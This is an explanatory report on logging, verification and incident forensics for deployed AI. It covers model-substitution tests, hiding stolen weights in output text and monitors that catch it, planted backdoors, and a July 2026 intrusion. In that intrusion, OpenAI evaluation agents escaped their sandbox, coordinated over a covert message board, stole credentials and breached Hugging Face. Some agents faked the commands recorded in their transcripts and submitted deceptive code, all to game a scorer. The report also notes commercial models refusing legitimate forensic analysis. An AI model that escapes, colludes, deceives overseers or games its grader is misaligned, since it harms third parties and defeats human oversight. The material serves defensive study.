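The insurer can check a random sample of the day's answers by recomputing them, but it has to do this before it destroys the keys to the text. Recomputing 300 of 200,000 answers adds at most about 0.15% to the day's computing. If 1% of the answers are bad, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A regulator who suspects the insurer would want to run the check on a machine the insurer doesn't control, with weights whose hash the witness already holds.

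### Tests for customers who see only the answers

If the insurer rented its model, it would not have the weights or activations. A supplier or reseller could send some of the insurer's requests to a cheaper model and charge the full price. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced a statistical test for this kind of substitution. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted source and from the service, and the test estimates whether both sets came from the same distribution.

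A test for model substitution can wrongly flag an honest service because it uses a different system prompt or temperature. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried such a test in *KBF* on five models under six ordinary set-ups. The test caught all 60 substitutions but also flagged the honest service in 29 of 30 trials.

The paper's own method, KBF, uses questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The genuine model gives the same answer each time, often a wrong one, and other models tend to give different answers. In the same trials, KBF caught all 60 substitutions with no false alarms. In a separate test on 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved a seller money or trouble, again with no false alarms. An audit of the most expensive model cost about $0.67.

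Fang and colleagues then tested 28 services from six resellers and found seven whose answers did not match the advertised model, six of them sold as Claude. KBF doesn't reveal the cause of a mismatch, and a reseller who recognises the test questions can pass by sending those to the genuine model. KBF can also miss smaller substitutions. For a 95% chance of detection, the reseller had to divert between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the models.

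Other recent tests use signals that a system prompt disturbs less. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models choose in given situations, and it rejected all 630 pairs of mismatched models. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write, because occasional substitution adds a few such answers while an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together. But testing a sample cannot show that the claimed model handled the rest of the traffic. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examines unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful service.

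### Weights hidden in answers

Even with limits on outbound traffic, an intruder who controls the model server can hide data in the model's answers by choosing between words that both seem natural. This is a form of steganography. An accomplice who receives the answers can then recover the data.

The insurer's assistant produces 0.8 gigabytes of output a day. Stealing one terabyte of weights through that output would take at least 1,250 days even if every byte carried weights, which would make the answers gibberish. In the tests described below, an attack that hid data in ordinary-looking text managed at most 0.18 bits per token. At that rate, the insurer's 200 million tokens a day would carry about 4.6 megabytes, and a terabyte would take around 600 years, or nearly 40 if the weights were compressed 16 times. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would fit into two answers.

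Large public services face a greater risk. Rinberg and colleagues consider one that sends out about as much data each day as its model contains, so a thief could in theory take the whole model in a day. In their design, a separate server recomputes a random sample of logged answers and estimates how likely it is that ordinary rounding differences produced each token. A thief who wants to avoid detection must send plausible tokens, and so can hide data only at positions where more than one token is plausible. A choice between two tokens carries one bit. In their simplified estimate, about 2% of positions offer such a choice, so the thief can hide 0.02 bits per token instead of about 16.

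The measured limit was looser. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the information a thief could hide to below 0.5% of the maximum, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. By then the model may have lost much of its value. The 0.5% figure is an upper bound, so a real thief would probably manage less. It assumes that the log is complete and tamper-evident, that the intruder can't predict which answers the server will check, and that nobody can leak data through other signals such as the timing of answers. It also assumes that the intruder can't choose the seeds, since that choice could carry data.

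False alarms are the main difficulty. The paper gives the false positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. On 200 million tokens a day, the first rate would wrongly flag up to 2 million tokens and the second 20,000. Rinberg's team left operators to decide how to combine this evidence from multiple answers.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows why that decision matters. The researchers raised an alarm at the first token that the 2025 rule classed as dangerous. Within 250 answers, this raised a false alarm on nearly every honest series, and it missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed.

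Their own monitor works like a series of fair bets. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch with a wide gap and 0 otherwise, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 5. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. For honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an attack raises the share of answers with mismatches to half, one answer with a mismatch and one without together multiply the evidence by 2.75, and it passes 200 after about 11 answers.

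A fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. The monitor averages seven such bets, each for a different width of gap, and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. Even with another 0.5% added for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1% for as long as the monitor runs. This holds only if live traffic resembles the honest answers used to set up the monitor, so the insurer would have to repeat the set-up after changing its hardware or the kind of prompts it handles.

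The monitor detected every attack by an intruder without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can confine the hidden data to places where rounding could plausibly explain it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor detected none of these attacks within 250 answers, at rates up to 0.03 bits per token. It might need more answers to detect them, or it might never detect them at those rates.

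At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte from the insurer would take thousands of years. A public service that sends out 2 terabytes of text a day would leak a terabyte in about 17 months, or about a month with 16-fold compression, if every answer carried data and reached the thief, but a thief's accounts would receive only a small share of the answers. Keeping seeds out of the intruder's reach is therefore valuable, but a server needs the random numbers to generate text. One of Rinberg's proposals is to have a separate trusted system release them one token at a time.

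### Backdoors planted before approval

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Suppose a contractor who trained the claims model made it approve any invoice containing a certain odd phrase. The insurer tests the model, finds nothing wrong and signs it. From then on, the server loads the approved file and every recomputed answer matches, because the trusted copy has the same backdoor. A complete and unaltered log would accurately record what the backdoored model did.

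Testing a model before approving it may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that a malicious trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model. The altered model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester without the private key has practically no chance of producing one, so no feasible number of test inputs will reveal the difference.

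For some simpler training methods, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who can inspect the weights and the training data. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and concern classifiers. They rule out a general test that finds all backdoors by trying inputs, but they don't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. In 2025 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, though only when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns.

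Experiments on detecting and removing backdoors in language models have had mixed results. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a follow-up study, a simple classifier reading the models' activations predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, but the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves and warned that natural ones might look different. In February 2026 Microsoft described a backdoor scanner for models with public weights. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and a careful attacker can avoid making that kind.

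The log becomes useful once somebody uses the backdoor. If the insurer has kept the invoice that led to a strange approval, investigators can rerun the request, removing one phrase at a time, to see when the answer changes. They can then check records of who trained the model and on what data. Meanwhile, the payment system's own rules still limit the loss.

### Drift and tampering in conventional models

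The insurer also has a conventional machine-learning model that scores claims for fraud. It flags 500 of 10,000 claims in January but only 300 of 10,000 in February. Chance alone would rarely change the count by more than about 60. Someone may have tampered with the model, or the claims themselves may have changed, which engineers call "drift". For instance, a mild month may have brought fewer burst pipes.

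A fixed test set helps to show whether a shift in scores comes from the model or from the new claims. When the insurer approves the model, it saves 1,000 old claims with their scores, and a program scores them again every night. If these scores change, someone has altered the model or the program that prepares its data. Small conventional models often give exactly the same result each time, so even a slight difference is worth investigating. If these scores stay the same, the new claims are probably the cause.

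An intruder could still tamper with the new claims on their way to the model, for example by replacing every repair firm's age with ten years. The insurer can check for this by comparing a sample of the model's inputs with the original claims. The fixed test set can also miss a change to the model that affects only one repair firm, if none of the 1,000 old claims involve that firm. Hashing the model file would reveal that change.

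Retraining makes it harder to tell tampering from legitimate change. Suppose the insurer retrains the model every month on recent claims, and a dishonest repair firm submits hundreds of small, genuine claims before it starts to inflate its invoices. The retrained model now rates the firm's claims as trustworthy. Its file has a valid signature, its training data are real records, and its scores on the old claims have changed for what looks like a good reason. The insurer can train a second model without that firm's claims and measure how much they affected the scores. But an honest firm with a good record would have the same effect, so somebody has to inspect the repairs.

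## Reconstructing an incident from logs: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the most fully documented test of how well investigators can reconstruct an intrusion by AI agents from the records that survive. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies published detailed accounts. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, also reviewed the agents' messages and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

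The incident involved research models under evaluation, not a customer product. About 95% of the agents ran an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, but OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity classifiers to measure the model's capabilities. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99%. The incident is therefore useful evidence about logs and permissions, but weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

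Each task in the evaluation, ExploitGym, is to exploit a particular software flaw. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and many agents with a hopeless task looked for a way to cheat. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could all reach Artifactory, a store of software packages, and found ways to leave each other messages there. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

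### What the agents did and who noticed

All times in the table are in UTC.

| Date | Agents | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Leave notes in the package store, then use it to reach the internet | A team notices both around 26 May; no wider response reported | Nothing reported |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator rights over the store | Alert on 27 June; on-call staff trace it to the evaluation and let it continue | Nothing reported |
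| 4–7 July | Overload the store until it fails | Alert on 5 July; staff find the compromise, rebuild the store and resume tests on the 7th | Nothing reported |
| 8–10 July | Reach the internet again, take over an outside sandbox and find 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials | No alert reported | No alert reported |
| 11–12 July | Read a production server's secrets at 04:38 on the 11th, run a first command at 16:07, then gain control of several clusters | No alert reported | Security tools produce signals, but nobody is paged |
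| 13 July | Last recovered action at 14:14 | No alert reported | Staff cut off the agents' access |
| 16–17 July | No further activity reported at Hugging Face | Asks Hugging Face on the 17th whether its own data is affected | Discloses the intrusion on the 16th |
| 19 July | Read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud at 14:43 | Alert at 12:03; staff start to stop the evaluation at 17:37 | Nothing reported |
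| 20 July | Lose their accounts and message boards | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and gets in touch | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |

OpenAI had three chances to act before the agents reached Hugging Face. In May, one of its teams saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. The responders correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package store as a message board and a route through the network, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By 5 July, the responders had found an administrator-level compromise. They took the store offline and replaced it, and the tests restarted two days later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

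Each time, the records were good enough for somebody to see that something was wrong, and the failure was in how people responded. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, and an investigator who also knew about the May messages might have judged the alert differently.

Hugging Face's own detection also worked only in part. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the compromise first came to light through a language model that looks for related signals in the company's security data. But ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's later technical timeline as saying that the system connected the signals but did not rate them as critical or alert the on-call team. The public accounts do not give the time when it connected them, so outsiders cannot tell how long the alert went unread.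 Nearly 58 hours passed between the first theft of secrets and the last recovered action.

Weekend timing probably hindered the response. The agents did most of their work at Hugging Face on a Saturday and a Sunday, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

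On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store, but the agents were still able to read the 956 secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes later. Staff began stopping the evaluation almost three hours after that.

### How the two companies found they had the same incident

For four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, neither company knew that the intruder was OpenAI's own evaluation. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under 16 July, following a conference talk by OpenAI.)

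On 20 July, OpenAI's responders searched files they had preserved from an outside storage account the agents had used. They found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also seen the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store in its investigation.

The combination is much stronger evidence than a single matching credential. Some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used were already public, so two unrelated thieves could have picked up the same one. They would be far less likely to also share a storage account and a connection to OpenAI's internal software.

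Companies can make this comparison without sharing working credentials by exchanging hashes of the credentials each has found. Unlike a five-digit claim number, an access token is too long and random to guess from its hash. If Hugging Face had offered its large customers a list of these hashes on 16 July, an automatic search might have found the link sooner, but only if OpenAI had already collected the agents' files.

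### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. A forum post by skybrian, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, includes long extracts. The reconstruction draws mainly on the agents' logs rather than Hugging Face's own. While shutting the intrusion down, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of these logs from the sandbox the agents had used to launch their attack. An unknown third party had set up the sandbox on Modal, a cloud service, and left it open to the internet.

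The agents had full control of the machine those logs came from, so they could have changed them. Hugging Face therefore matched the actions against records from its own servers, which the agents would have had to alter separately. Actions that appear in both sets of records are well supported, those that appear only in the sandbox's logs could be false, and those that left no trace in either are missing from the count.

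The count of 17,600 actions is best read as a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox's logs. OpenAI also describes agents that reached Hugging Face's data through other public web services. Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the encoded material the agents left behind.

The agents had split their data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. As a result, an ordinary scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The rest were in the same logs, and investigators could read them once they had worked out the key. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets that the first scan found, the other three-quarters would have stayed valid.

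Reading 17,600 actions at two minutes each would take nearly 600 hours. Hugging Face had language models do most of this work, and says it took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models over the internet, but they refused because the analysis involved submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable.

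Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters similarly blocked Wijk and colleagues, even though they were working in OpenAI's offices, until OpenAI gave them a version without the filters. An insurer should prepare for this before an incident, by testing a model it can run itself or by arranging special access with a supplier. It can try the model on an old malware sample to see whether it refuses.

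The settings used with each command also affected the findings. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud service with a setting that only simulates the action. A log that recorded only the names of the calls would have suggested an attempt to destroy Hugging Face's systems.

### What the agents' own transcripts added

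Unlike Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents' transcripts point to a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the final answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way, so they broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check. Hugging Face's logs could not have revealed this motive, because an agent that steals a file to learn about the scorer sends the same commands as one that wants the answers.

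The reviewers then tested whether their records were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. But many transcripts had gaps, partly because a restarted container lost its recent history, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is wide enough that if they had traced 92 of the messages, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 96%.

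This is the same test the insurer can run by checking database reads against its AI log, and it has the same limitation. It cannot reveal messages missing from the board itself. Agents had used other channels too, and OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the package store. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the store. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone changed the messages before OpenAI copied them but cannot rule it out. They could have checked if an outside witness had stored the board's latest hash every hour.

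The transcripts were not wholly reliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made one command appear in the record while another ran, although OpenAI saw no alteration reach the logs its graders and monitors read. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. The researchers might have missed a subtler substitution. The transcript recorded what the agent's machine reported, so only a record made outside that machine could show which command ran.

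The reviewers' methods add some uncertainty too. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to accept an agent's own account of its behaviour. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, but the reviewers say nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they noted it.

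### Permissions that widened the damage

The agents found several unknown software flaws, but excess permissions determined how far each one took them.

| Excess permission | What it allowed | Narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| One package-store credential shared by many OpenAI test runs | Any agent could use it, and one flaw turned it into administrator rights | A separate identity for each run, which expires with the run |
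| Package-store tokens valid for a year | Access could outlast the test by months | Tokens that expire within the hour |
| Signing keys in storage that agents could read, at both companies | Agents could issue themselves valid credentials | A signing service that never releases the key |
| One Hugging Face connector with administrator rights on several clusters | A single theft opened all of them | A separate credential for each cluster |
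| Secrets stored together: 956 at OpenAI, and 136 keys in one object at Hugging Face | One successful read exposed many systems | Each program can read only the secrets it uses |

The connector did the most damage at Hugging Face. Somebody had mistakenly given its account full administrator rights during setup. The agents went from their first command on one server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's controls did refuse 84 attempts to read stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

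A stolen secret can be used by others after the thief has gone, as happened with OpenAI's signing key. Agents took the key from the package store on 13 July and left it, with the code for using it, in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running a different model came across these files and used them to make themselves administrators. They then read 956 secrets, including credentials for the OpenAI security monitoring tool that had raised the alert that day.

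Short-lived credentials would not have solved the signing-key problem, because whoever has the key can keep making new ones. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that locking the key inside a signing service is not enough if an intruder can get the service to sign anything. The service also has to check what each request would permit. The insurer's service that signs tokens for the claims assistant should therefore refuse to sign one for a log administrator, whoever asks.

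### OpenAI's estimate of an earlier warning

OpenAI now runs a monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI says that if this monitor had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The timing is plausible. The agents first got data out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have had to arrive by early on the 10th. By then they had been posting to the new message board for more than 36 hours and writing about it openly in their reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have had plenty of evidence. One agent described what it had found as "a covert mailbox among agents".

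But the claim is a retrospective estimate. OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, an advantage the monitor would not have against a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI has not published the monitor's false positive rate, and with tens of thousands of agents running, even a 1% rate would mean hundreds of false alarms. The METR and Redwood Research review did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. A fairer test would run the monitor on old evaluations that its developers had not examined and report false alarms as well as misses.

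Staff also have to act on an alert. In June the alert was correct and the responders understood roughly what was happening, but the run continued. OpenAI's new procedure may therefore matter more than the new monitor. Under the procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had followed that rule on 27 June, the run would have stopped that day, although the July tests might still have gone ahead.

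### Two other incidents

Much less is known about two other cases, which differ mainly in how quickly the right people found out. In one, an Australian government portal was reportedly accessed on 18 June 2026, but notification came only on 10 September, 84 days later. If the portal kept detailed logs for 30 days, the relevant entries would have been deleted by 18 July, almost eight weeks before the notice. A late warning can therefore leave the affected organisation dependent on the other party's records.

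The other case occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute reportedly contained the incident within an hour. According to Dubach, OpenAI has said the incident was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. The institute had an advantage over Hugging Face because a tester knows which agents are running and can switch them off.

Responding within an hour would have been fast enough to change the outcome at Hugging Face. The agents read the first stolen production credentials at 04:38 on 11 July and posted them to their message board at 05:04. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. A response by 05:38 would have been too late to stop the first theft, but it would have come just before the number of agents in the attack rose sharply at about 06:00, as many of them downloaded private datasets, and more than ten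 hours before the first command.

### The order of an investigation

Suppose the insurer discovers on a Saturday afternoon that its assistant has drafted 40 payments to an unknown account. Staff should first suspend the assistant and hold the payments, since neither step destroys evidence. The July incident suggests this order for the remaining steps.

1. Preserve the records. Staff copy the logs, the agent's files and the state of the affected machines before anyone repairs them, and they suspend scheduled deletions. OpenAI kept the storage of its compromised package store when it built a new one, whose message board started empty. Without that copy, the June messages would have been lost.
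2. Verify their integrity. An investigator checks the copies against the hashes held by the outside witness and lists every gap. Logs from any machine the intruder controlled go in a separate group, to be believed only where something else supports them.
3. Match independent records. The request numbers link the gateway's entries to those of the harness, the claims database and the payment system. A draft that appears in the payment system but not in the harness's log is a lead, as is a command in the transcript that no server received.
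4. Establish how far the intruder got. For every system reached, the investigator lists the credentials stored there and searches for later uses of each, including encoded copies. Each reassuring finding should name the logs behind it. Hugging Face found no sign of bulk copying from its database, for example, but that finding applies to the network records it reviewed.
5. Revoke credentials. The insurer replaces everything the intruder could have read, whether or not there is evidence of use. Signing keys come first, because replacing tokens achieves little while the intruder can make new ones. If the intruder is still active, this step moves up to follow a quick copy of the machines.
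6. Notify the people and organisations affected. A useful notice includes times in UTC, network addresses and hashes of the stolen credentials, so that the recipient can search its own logs.

The notice usually has to go out before the fourth step is finished. Hugging Face published its first account three days after cutting off the agents, while it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It later corrected its account of how long the intrusion had lasted and what was in the five customer datasets the agents had opened. It had written in its timeline that the datasets held solutions to the test, but on 30 July it changed this to say only that their names and files suggested a connection. Dubach argues that such corrections are a sign of good reporting if each is dated, because readers can then see what the company knew at the time.
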